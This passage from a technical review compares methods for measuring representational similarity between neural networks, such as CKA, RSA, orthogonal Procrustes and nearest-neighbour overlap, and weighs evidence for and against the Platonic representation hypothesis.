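Suppose one pair of layers has a real score of 0.50 and a chance threshold of 0.10, while another has a real score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.40. Calibrating the highest real score, 0.50, against the highest shuffled score, which will be around 0.40, gives 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. If the highest shuffled score rises quickly with model size, the correction can hide or reverse a real trend.

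The study compared four families of language models with the same 17 vision models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA score.

| Family | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
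| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the real score rose faster than the highest baseline, but it disappeared or weakened sharply in the other families. When Shi and colleagues used only the middle layers or only the last layers, without searching across layers, larger models still tended to have higher calibrated scores in all four families. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

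Their evidence has weaknesses too. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. In LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, although they had predicted it wouldn't. A mismatch between layers therefore can't be the whole explanation in that family.

How researchers prepare the vectors can matter even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With this preparation, the chance-corrected trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. So extreme activations can affect the neighbour trend too, even though its chance baseline doesn't depend on width.

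### Sampled neurons and noisy training data

Similarity scores can also be too low. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) showed that CKA and canonical correlation analysis underestimate the similarity between a model and a full population of neurons in the brain when researchers can record only a small sample of those neurons. With few neurons, the sample's principal directions deviate from the population's, and weaker directions can't be distinguished from the rest. Kang, Canatar and Chung partly correct for this by assuming that variance falls across successive directions according to a power law.

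This is consistent with the finding that width inflates CKA, because in both cases the score rises with the number of columns. The studies differ in what they treat as the correct answer. Kang and colleagues keep the inputs fixed and ask what CKA would be if they could record every neuron. Gröger and colleagues take the columns as given and ask whether the similarity reflects more than a limited set of inputs. Their question is usually the relevant one for language models, because researchers can record every coordinate.

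The quality of the training data can change the representations themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets, then measured how well closeness in one network predicted closeness in another. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between what two copies learn. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Then

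ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

With S = 4, the correlation is 0.33 at α = 0.5, falls to zero as α approaches 1, and reaches 0.8 at α = 2. The dip occurs where the network has just enough freedom to fit all its training examples, including their noise. Nonlinear networks and image classifiers showed a similar pattern.

Umar and Laio found that less noise always increased agreement between networks, but more data sometimes reduced it. Networks that generalised better weren't always more alike. This counts against treating agreement as a general sign of quality, although their networks were far smaller and simpler than the ones in the Platonic experiments.

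### Larger collections and newer models

Koepke and colleagues question the nearest-neighbour evidence for convergence. In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent, and some have little to do with the original image. Two models may agree on them only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model's nearest neighbours for a car might be cars in the same pose, while a language model's might be captions about the same make.

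With k = 10, the nearest-neighbour overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Two language models, or two vision models, still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1 percent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also reports fairly stable scores when k grows in proportion to the collection.

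The link with language ability followed the same pattern. On a million pairs, the link vanished for k = 10 but returned when k was 1 percent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is actually coarse. Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test stricter when k is fixed, and they attribute at least part of the drop to this.

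Newer models also depart from the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, these models' agreement with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision models may have limited agreement, since the researchers didn't improve them alongside the language models, but agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

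### Defences of broader convergence

Phillip Isola, the 2024 paper's senior author, defended its approach in Quanta Magazine in January 2026, before the correction appeared. He argued that the aim of science is to find universals, and that finding what models have in common explains more than listing their differences. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the paper's four authors and is a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He objected that the Wikipedia images and captions contain similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to describe in words.

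Other researchers remain convinced that models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence as "overwhelming" and counts the work of Gröger and colleagues as part of it, but notes there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) defend convergence beyond close neighbours more directly in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They argue that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because CKA differs from shared neighbours both in covering the whole collection and in depending on numerical distances rather than only on which inputs are related. To separate the two, they linked all the inputs in each model into the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. After the same shuffling correction, this overlap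 still generally rose with model ability.

You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. The more they penalised these differences, the weaker the trend became, for the trees and for close neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are related across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

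However, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of the links shared by language and vision models, so the overlap between trees mostly repeats the neighbour result for k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, matched more often than chance in at least 93 percent of the model pairs. Whether they match more often in larger models is still unclear, since the trend Shi and colleagues measured in BLOOMZ wasn't statistically significant.

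## Which properties of a text the agreement depends on

Two models could get the same similarity score because their representations agree on topic, on grammar or only on sentence length. To find out what the agreement depends on, Wu and Khosla chose or altered sentences so that some properties stayed fixed while others changed. Their 16 models were eight encoder models such as BERT, two versions of GPT-2, and six newer left-to-right models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they averaged each sentence's token vectors at the second-to-last layer. Their scores are averages over pairs of models.

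### Correlating two tables of distances

Their basic measure is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which starts with a table, for each model, of the distances between its representations of every pair of inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that this table shows which distinctions between inputs are large in a representation and which are small.

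Wu and Khosla define the distance between two sentences as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors. They rank all the distances in each model from smallest to largest, then correlate the two sets of ranks. This correlation, the RSA score, is 1 if both models put the distances in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For example, four sentences form six pairs, and if one model ranks their distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, the score is 0.83.

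This version of RSA uses only the order of the distances, so stretching them unevenly doesn't change the result if their order stays the same. Shi and colleagues point out that such stretching can lower CKA even though every input keeps the same neighbours.

### Giving more weight to close pairs

Most pairs of sentences in a varied collection are far apart, so distant pairs dominate the RSA score. But close pairs may matter more for what a model can do with a representation. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) argues that local distances determine which inputs a representation can distinguish, while it may matter less whether two clusters are far apart or very far apart.

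Wu and Khosla's neighbourhood-weighted RSA gives each pair of sentences a weight W:

NW-RSA = Σ W·u·v / √(Σ W·u² · Σ W·v²)

The sums run over all pairs of sentences. For each pair, u and v are the ranks of its distance in the two models, each minus that model's weighted average rank. In one version, the weight W is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest in at least one model, and 0 otherwise. In another, W decreases gradually with distance. If every pair has the same weight, the formula gives ordinary RSA.

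The formula doesn't necessarily give close pairs a lower score, as Wu and Khosla showed with 20 artificial points in five clusters. In one case, both representations had identical clusters but arranged them differently in space, and the weighted score was 1.00 for up to three neighbours, while ordinary RSA was 0.14. In the other case, the clusters stayed in place but the points inside each one swapped positions, and the weighted score was −0.16 for one neighbour, while ordinary RSA was 0.93.

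The language models showed a milder version of the second case. On two collections of 10,000 web sentences each, agreement was near 0.10 for neighbourhoods of 50 sentences, about 0.31 for neighbourhoods of 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs. The gradual weights gave the same pattern.

However, this doesn't prove that the models differ more over close pairs than over distant ones. In the six-pair example, every rank is off by one, yet the correlation is −1 over the two closest pairs, 0.6 over the four closest and 0.83 over all six. Equal errors lower the correlation more when the true differences are small, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. The artificial clusters show that the weighted score can fall as neighbourhoods grow, but not how it would behave if the models' errors were equally large everywhere. Adding the same amount of random noise to all of one model's distances,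 then recomputing the curve, would help show how much of the gap this effect explains.

### Low local agreement can still grow

The low local scores are compatible with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that agreement about neighbours clearly grows with model ability, while overall agreement mostly doesn't. Wu and Khosla compared close and distant pairs within the same two models, whereas Gröger and colleagues compared weaker models with stronger ones. Suppose two small models score 0.05 on close pairs and 0.50 overall, and two large models score 0.15 and 0.50. Local agreement is lower than overall agreement in both cases, but only local agreement grows.

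The measures also differ. Wolfram and Schein matched layers across models by counting shared neighbours, which tests whether the models place the same texts close together, while weighted RSA tests whether they rank the distances between texts similarly. Two models could list the same ten neighbours for every sentence, and so score perfectly on shared neighbours, but rank those neighbours differently. Another difference is that Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models rather than with other language models.

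### Sentences that share one property

Wu and Khosla next looked at groups of sentences that were alike in one respect. For each of five properties, they computed ordinary RSA within each of 150 groups of 50 sentences and, for comparison, across 150 sentences from different groups.

| What the sentences in a group share | What varies | Average RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Task or correct answer | Phrasing and framing | 0.52 |
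| Meaning | Wording and grammar | 0.50 |
| No chosen property (comparison) | Everything | 0.48 |
| Surrounding context | The sentence within that context | 0.46 |
| Relations between people or things | Which people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |

Most of these scores are near the comparison score. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models agree about more than broad differences between unrelated sentences. This conclusion is compatible with the low scores for close pairs, because sentences with the same meaning or context aren't necessarily close together in a model.

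RSA within a group measures agreement only about properties that vary within that group. The score of 0.50 for groups that share a meaning therefore shows that models largely agree about which paraphrases are worded alike, not that they agree about meaning. Models agree least within groups that share a grammatical form but vary in content.

Grammatical form, or something correlated with it, may therefore account for part of the agreement on ordinary sentences. Sentence length is one candidate, because sentences with the same structure tend to have similar lengths. Since length affects averaged token vectors, it could make different models' distances look alike. Repeating the comparison with unrelated sentences of equal length would test this.

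The low score for shared grammar is fairly robust. It was the lowest of the five at every layer, and also under two measures that fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's and check how well they match. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, while the other measure allows any linear map. The result for shared context is less stable, because its score fell well below the comparison score under both measures.

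One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generated all the sentences in these groups, and a second model checked them. Grammar was by far the hardest property to hold fixed. The process discarded at least 16,048 sentences because of grammar, compared with 27 because of shared context, so the remaining sentences may be unusual in other ways.

### Altering the text for one model

A more direct way to test whether a property matters is to change it. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues did this when comparing language models with brain scans in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024). They kept the brain responses to 627 sentences but gave the models versions with reordered or missing words, or different sentences that were more or less similar in meaning. Word meaning contributed more than syntax to the similarity between the models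 and the brain responses.

Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA applies the same idea to two language models. Model A reads only the original sentences. For model B, the table contains the distances

D(i, j) = d(f(xᵢ), f(g(xⱼ)))

where f gives the model's vector for a sentence and g alters the sentence. Each entry is the distance between one original sentence and the altered version of another. The score is the rank correlation between this table and model A's distances for the originals. If g changes nothing, the result is ordinary RSA, so any drop below that measures the effect of the alteration.

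They tested four alterations, using 750 pairs of sentences from existing datasets for each.

| Property | Original | Alteration | Effect on RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical syntax | The journalist investigated which athlete the team had recruited. | The ending becomes "which team the athlete had joined" | Very small |
| Event roles | The president advised the doctor. | The president and the doctor swap places | Very small |
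| Discourse structure | The boy kicked the ball. The ball rolled away. | The two sentences swap places | Very small |
| Logical scope | Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel. | "Nobody" becomes "A person" | Falls from 0.43 to 0.18 |

Logical scope also had the largest effect at every depth and under both mapping measures. For these measures, Wu and Khosla fitted the map on the original sentences and kept it fixed for the altered ones.

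Models may still represent who advised whom, despite the three small effects. The altered sentence is still about a president, a doctor and advice, so it stays closer to other sentences about doctors than to sentences about bicycles. A model could represent the swap with a small but reliable difference that later layers could use. The most direct evidence would be the distance between a sentence and its altered version, but counterfactual RSA leaves those distances out because the matching entries in model A's table are always zero.

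The large effect of logical scope could also have more than one explanation. In the example, this alteration replaces a word, while the changes to event roles and discourse only reorder the text. Averaging the token vectors discards much of the information about order, which makes reordering harder to detect. Wu and Khosla note that the effect of logical scope is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle ones, which suggests that the different words aren't its only cause. But they acknowledge that each alteration may change several properties at once, so the experiment shows sensitivity to the alteration without identifying which property is responsible. A useful control would replace one word in each sentence without affecting negation.

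The drop also depends on the mix of sentences. Suppose negation shifts every sentence's vector by the same amount in a direction unrelated to topic. If all the originals contained a negation and the alteration removed it, every distance would grow in the same way, so their order would stay the same and the score wouldn't fall. If only half the originals contained one, pairs that used to match on negation would now differ, and vice versa. The score would then fall, even though the models would treat negation as before.

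### Scrambled sentences and invented words

Wu and Khosla also altered the text for only one of the two models, but made more drastic changes, using 750 sentences of 18 to 35 words. RSA was 0.47 when both models read the originals and 0.44 when one read paraphrases. It fell to 0.22 when one model read the words in random order and to 0.21 when it read a shuffled list of the content words. Agreement therefore depends on more than which words a sentence contains. But scrambling also removed the punctuation, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of losing the word order.

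In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals almost as well as the originals matched each other, and better than paraphrases did. Before the end of the early layers, paraphrases matched better than scrambled sentences. This supports what the Pythia comparisons suggested, that early layers of different models look alike partly because they still reflect the individual words.

In another experiment, both models read the same altered text, so the scores measure how closely their representations of unusual input agree. Wu and Khosla started with 750 human-written sentences and removed real words, sentence structure or both. To remove real words, they replaced the content words with invented ones of similar length and spelling but kept the grammar, so "The boy kicked the ball" might become "The bep nusked the dall". Researchers call such sentences jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's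 poem.

Agreement was highest for natural sentences and stayed at about 0.48 when only one word was invented. It was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for jabberwocky and 0.31 for lists of invented words. An older set of test sentences showed a similar drop but smaller differences among the three unnatural conditions.

Two models can therefore agree substantially on meaningless text. One likely reason is that each real word always had the same invented replacement, so lists made from sentences with words in common also had invented words in common, and any model might place those lists close together. Differences in the lists' lengths may also have contributed. Word overlap and length could contribute to the agreement on natural sentences too, so 0.31 may be a more useful baseline for this experiment than zero.

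Agreement also varies from one ordinary sentence to another. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, measured agreement one sentence at a time. They rotated many models' vectors towards a common average, then computed how similar the models' vectors were for each new sentence. Sentences with high agreement within one group of language models tended to have high agreement within other groups too, although the correlation was only moderate when the groups came from different model families.

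Their results also show that models can place individual sentences consistently despite agreeing only weakly about close distances. After the rotation, they took a sentence's vector in one model and looked for the closest vector among those of 300 new sentences in another model. The closest vector belonged to the same sentence in 55 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.3 percent by chance.

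### Subtracting what two sentences share

Counterfactual RSA can miss small grammatical distinctions because differences in topic dominate the distances. To reduce this problem, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one word or phrase, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The dog barks" and "The dog bark". They subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's, which should cancel most of what the sentences share and leave the effect of the grammatical error.

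They did this for 150,000 pairs in 104 models, then checked whether the same differences were most alike in each model. In a sample of a tenth of the pairs, counting the closest 1 percent as each difference's neighbours, two models shared an average of 47 percent of their neighbours in English, 41 percent in Chinese and 14 percent in Russian. Neighbours chosen at random would overlap by about 1 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the ranking to the amount of training data in each language. On the Chinese pairs, models trained only on English formed one cluster and most bilingual and multilingual models formed another, which supports a role for training data.

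But these scores require agreement only about the kind of error, and they depend on k. The English sample covered 67 kinds of error with about 100 pairs of each, and k was 67. Two models that grouped the pairs perfectly by kind but ordered each group at random would share about 67 of every 99 neighbours, or 68 percent. The same models would share 38 percent in Chinese, where k was 38, and 45 percent in Russian, where k was 45. The small gap between English and Chinese is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the languages, but the choice of k doesn't explain the much lower score for Russian.

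### The same rule in different words

Wu and Khosla's alterations mostly keep the words and change the structure, whereas Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, kept the structure and changed the words. They wrote sequences that follow simple rules, using two vocabularies with no words in common. The rule ABBA, for example, produces "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They compared a model with itself, using CKA to measure whether a layer arranged the sequences the same way in both vocabularies. Their version of CKA replaces dot products with a similarity score that falls as the distance between two vectors grows.

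In Qwen3-8B, CKA between the vocabularies rose in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these layers turn information about particular words into a representation of the rule. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families showed broadly the same pattern, though it was less smooth in Gemma.

Pattern length alone could explain the CKA result. The comparison used six rules with 50 sequences each in both vocabularies, but three of the rules had three symbols (ABA, ABB and AAB) and the others had four. A layer that represented only the length of the pattern would get a perfect score.

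A second test avoids this problem because all its rules have four symbols. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on one vocabulary to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested them on the other vocabulary. The probes worked best in the middle layers, where separate probes were less accurate at identifying the last visible word. This is better evidence that the middle layers represent the rule itself. To make the CKA result equally informative, one could shuffle the sequences among rules of the same length and check how far the score falls.

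## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can test a similarity measure by collecting models that differ in a known way and seeing whether the scores follow that difference. They can't check the scores against true values, because no one knows how similar two language models really are.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to build such tests. In grounding by prediction, a good measure should rate two models' representations as less similar if the models give different answers. Grounding by design relies on how the researchers trained the models. For example, if five models learned from correct labels and five from random ones, a good measure should rate two models from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test was also grounded by design.

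Each approach relies on an assumption that can fail. Two models may answer differently only because their final classifiers differ. Models with different training may also learn much the same thing, and models with nearly identical training may learn different things, as with the BERT models that diverged on HANS.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA and PWCCA alongside an older measure that researchers had often overlooked. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. If both matrices are centred and divided by their Frobenius norms, the squared distance is

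d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. These values measure how strongly the two representations vary together along matched pairs of directions. The result lies between 0 for a perfect match and 2. If one representation is narrower, researchers can add columns of zeros to it.

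The numerator of CKA sums the squares of the same singular values. Squaring gives the largest ones much more weight, so smaller directions affect Procrustes more than they affect CKA. The earlier example with four inputs shows this effect. Model A represents only a text's language, while model B also represents whether the text is a question. Halving the Procrustes result puts it on the same scale as 1 − CKA.

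| Version of model B | 1 − CKA | Procrustes, halved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Language feature multiplied by 3 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Question feature multiplied by 3 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

In the second row, the Procrustes distance is about eight times as large as the CKA one.

### Random starts and deleted directions

Ding and colleagues wanted measures to respond to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and to ignore other changes (specificity). They began with two informal checks on BERT.

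To test specificity, they compared two copies of BERT pretrained from different random starts. Such copies behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should be fairly close. But under PWCCA, layer 7 of the first copy was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first. CKA did better. It measured the second copy's layer 7 as closer to the first copy's layer 7 than the first copy's own layers 4 and 10 were. Procrustes could make this distinction only for layers at least four or five apart.

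To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer, starting with those that had the least variance. They then trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the directions that remained. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance between the reduced and original representations exceeded the usual distance between two copies of BERT with different random starts.

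| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe scored 80 percent on the full representation, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the time CKA detected the deletions, the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues write that CKA misses changes outside the top 10 principal directions, although deleting 97 percent of BERT's 768 directions would leave about 23. Kornblith and colleagues had defended CKA's emphasis on large directions because small ones may be mostly noise, but here the smaller directions held much of the information about sentiment.

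### Predicting performance on unfamiliar text

The check on random starts assumes that the choice of start makes no important difference, but sometimes it does. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced it with a test based on behaviour. They collected a set of representations and used the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They computed how far each of the others was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A distance measure that ignored the differences relevant to the task would score about 0. Even a good measure should score below 1, because representations differ in many ways that don't affect any one task.

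| What varied | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining start | Probe for matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and pretraining start | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining start | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
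| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was rarely the best, but it was always close to the best on the tasks where any measure did well, and it had the highest average. CKA was weakest when the researchers deleted directions, and PWCCA was weakest when layers varied, as the informal checks had suggested.

The HANS result is the most useful for judging whether similarity scores can reveal hidden differences. It uses the 100 BERT models that scored almost the same on MNLI. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary MNLI pairs, yet those distances were related to accuracy on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails. So some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random variation, which had looked like a fault, reflected real differences in behaviour.

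However, distances were measured from the model that did best on HANS, and identifying that model requires HANS scores. The correlation shows that models further from the best one tend to do worse. A developer with 100 unlabelled models and no special test set would still not know which model to measure from.

The last two rows come from 100 smaller BERT models, made by fine-tuning each of 10 pretrained models 10 times. Their accuracy on questions about antonyms and numbers varied considerably, but the scores barely correlated with it. For numbers, the correlations at most layers were indistinguishable from zero. For antonyms, they were about 0.2, which would be borderline significant even if all 100 models were independent, and they aren't, because they come from only 10 pretrained models. Ding and colleagues offer these models as a challenge for future measures. They suggest that the correlations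 may be low because accuracy varied too little, compared with a range of almost 60 percentage points on HANS, or because differences from pretraining obscured those from fine-tuning.

### Changing CKA without changing the model

Ding and colleagues showed that CKA can stay high while a representation loses useful information. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that it can also collapse when nothing useful has changed. They took a representation, made a copy, and moved some of the copy's rows a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

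ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/v · √P

Here ρ is the share of rows that stay in place, m is the average of those rows, v is the average squared length of all the rows, and P is the effective number of dimensions.

The result also covers a single outlier. Because CKA centres each representation, moving one row away from the rest has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ is 1/n for n inputs. If there are 10,000 inputs, P is 100 and the outlier originally had a typical length, CKA falls from 1 towards 0.001 as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 rows are unchanged. The move has to be very large for CKA to get close to 0.001, but it would not affect a later layer whose weights were at right angles to the direction of the move.

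Davari and colleagues took the vectors from an image classifier and moved those of one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered vectors fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90 percent accuracy. In another test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes and moved one cube. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its cube, but CKA soon dropped below 0.2. A common nonlinear version of CKA fell in the same way.

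They then trained networks to produce whatever CKA scores they chose. They started with a classifier that was 85.9 percent accurate and continued training it with one loss term that preserved its outputs and another that pushed its layer-by-layer similarity matrix towards a target. Accuracy was 85.5 percent when they made all the layers look alike and 85.4 percent when they made them look as different as possible. They also made the matrix resemble a drawing of a carrot, with 85.7 percent accuracy, and a goblin, with 85.3 percent.

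The same method removed the block structure from wide image networks while changing their accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In the network whose layers all looked alike, no one had specified how training should raise the scores, but it did so by moving part of one class far from everything else, much as in the proof.

CKA can also be high for networks that have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. CKA was high between their early layers, but the layers' image filters looked very different, and linear probes showed that the layers weren't equally useful.

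Most of these experiments involve deliberate manipulation, and all of them use image models or artificial data. They don't show that ordinary training often produces such misleading scores. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on all earlier work with CKA, but they recommend particular caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those downloaded from the internet. However, even without manipulation, language models produce outliers such as the extreme vectors of first tokens.

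### Six tests of 24 measures

The ReSi benchmark covers 24 measures, while Ding and colleagues compared only a few. It has six tests and uses 14 model designs for text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). The language models are BERT, the related model ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B, a left-to-right model with 1.7 billion parameters. All the tests use the last layer except the one that compares layers.

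No measure was consistently the best. Averaged over tests and datasets, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Ranking first for language doesn't mean it did well on every language test. The table shows its results for models fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews in the SST2 dataset.

| Known difference | Score by chance | BERT | ALBERT | SmolLM2-1.7B |
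|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between layers | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Outputs | 0 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0 | −0.06 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Random training labels | 0.29 (SmolLM2: 0.44) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Altered training text | 0.44 | 0.61 | – | – |

The first three rows are rank correlations, signed so that higher is better. BERT's 0.96 means that CKA almost always fell as two layers of the same model got further apart. This is the easiest test for a transformer, because its running sum alone would produce much the same pattern.

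For outputs, the researchers compared the probabilities that two models gave to "positive" and "negative" for each review. BERT's 0.48 means that models with more similar representations tended to give more similar probabilities, but with many exceptions. The accuracy test is cruder because it uses only the difference between two models' overall scores, and models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. In BERT, CKA had no relation to this difference.

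The last three rows show tests of whether CKA can be used to identify which models had the same kind of training. For the shortcut test, the researchers added a special token to each training review as a possible clue to the correct label. They trained three groups of five BERT models, with the token being right for 100, 89 or 56 percent of the reviews, depending on the group. At 56 percent the token was uninformative, because that was the share of reviews with the more common label. They then compared the models on reviews with random tokens.

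Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and in 30 of these both models come from the same group. The researchers ranked the pairs from most to least similar and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. For each same-group pair, one can calculate the share of same-group pairs among all pairs ranked at or above it. The area is roughly the average of these shares. If there were three same-group pairs, ranked first, second and fourth, the score would be (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 30/105, or 0.29, so BERT's 0.38 is only slightly better than chance.

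A score also depends on how the researchers made the vectors. These results use the vector of the token that BERT passes to its classifier. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens instead, CKA's score on BERT's shortcut test fell to 0.27, no better than chance.

### Why BERT may be harder

CKA did much better on the shortcut and accuracy tests for ALBERT and SmolLM2 than for BERT. One possible reason is that each BERT model started from a different pretraining run, while all the ALBERT models shared one pretrained model, as did all the SmolLM2 models. Differences from pretraining could hide the effect of a shortcut learned during fine-tuning. This explanation would also fit Ding and colleagues' results, in which scores followed HANS accuracy when the models had the same pretraining, but hardly followed accuracy on antonyms and numbers when their pretraining differed.

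Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because on MNLI, CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was only about 0.2 for all three kinds of model. The models also differ in size and design. Fine-tuning several copies of BERT from a single pretraining run and repeating the shortcut test would help settle the question. If pretraining is the cause, the tests on shared starting points are weak evidence about comparisons between models from different companies.

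The benchmark's known answers aren't completely certain either. Klabunde and colleagues used the models' accuracy to check that the groups behaved differently, and dropped groups that didn't. But they point out that two models that behave the same could still work differently inside, and a measure that detected this real difference would get a lower score.

*From Layers to Networks* uses both ReSi and Ding and colleagues' tests to evaluate new versions of CKA. It converts CKA's table of pairwise similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from one input to another. Taking several steps brings out broader patterns among the inputs, and multiplying the tables from several layers lets researchers compare whole networks instead of single layers. These versions achieved the best results so far in several of the tests, including correlation with outputs for language models. However, their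 adjustable settings give more chances to find one that suits a particular benchmark, so results on new models would be stronger evidence.

### Measures that disagree about the same models

The choice of measure would matter less if all reasonable measures ranked models in the same order. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, using 11 models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J and Pythia. They compared the last token's vector at the last layer. The right answer was not known, but disagreement between measures would show that a ranking depended on the measure.

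They used four measures that all ignore rotation, reflection and overall scale. One was orthogonal Procrustes, and another was aligned cosine similarity, which applies the same kind of rotation and then averages the cosine similarity between matching rows. The third subtracts one model's table of pairwise cosine similarities from the other's and measures the size of the difference. The fourth, Jaccard similarity, is a variant of mutual k-nearest neighbours that divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one.

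On Winogrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, the four measures' rankings of model pairs had an average correlation of only 0.35. Falcon stood out under Procrustes and Jaccard similarity. Under the other two measures it stood out less, and GPT-J and OPT seemed more unusual. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems for which the researchers added two models trained on code, the average correlation was 0.65.

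Two measures can ignore the same changes to a representation but weight the remaining differences differently. For example, Procrustes adds up distances over all the inputs, while Jaccard similarity depends only on close neighbours.

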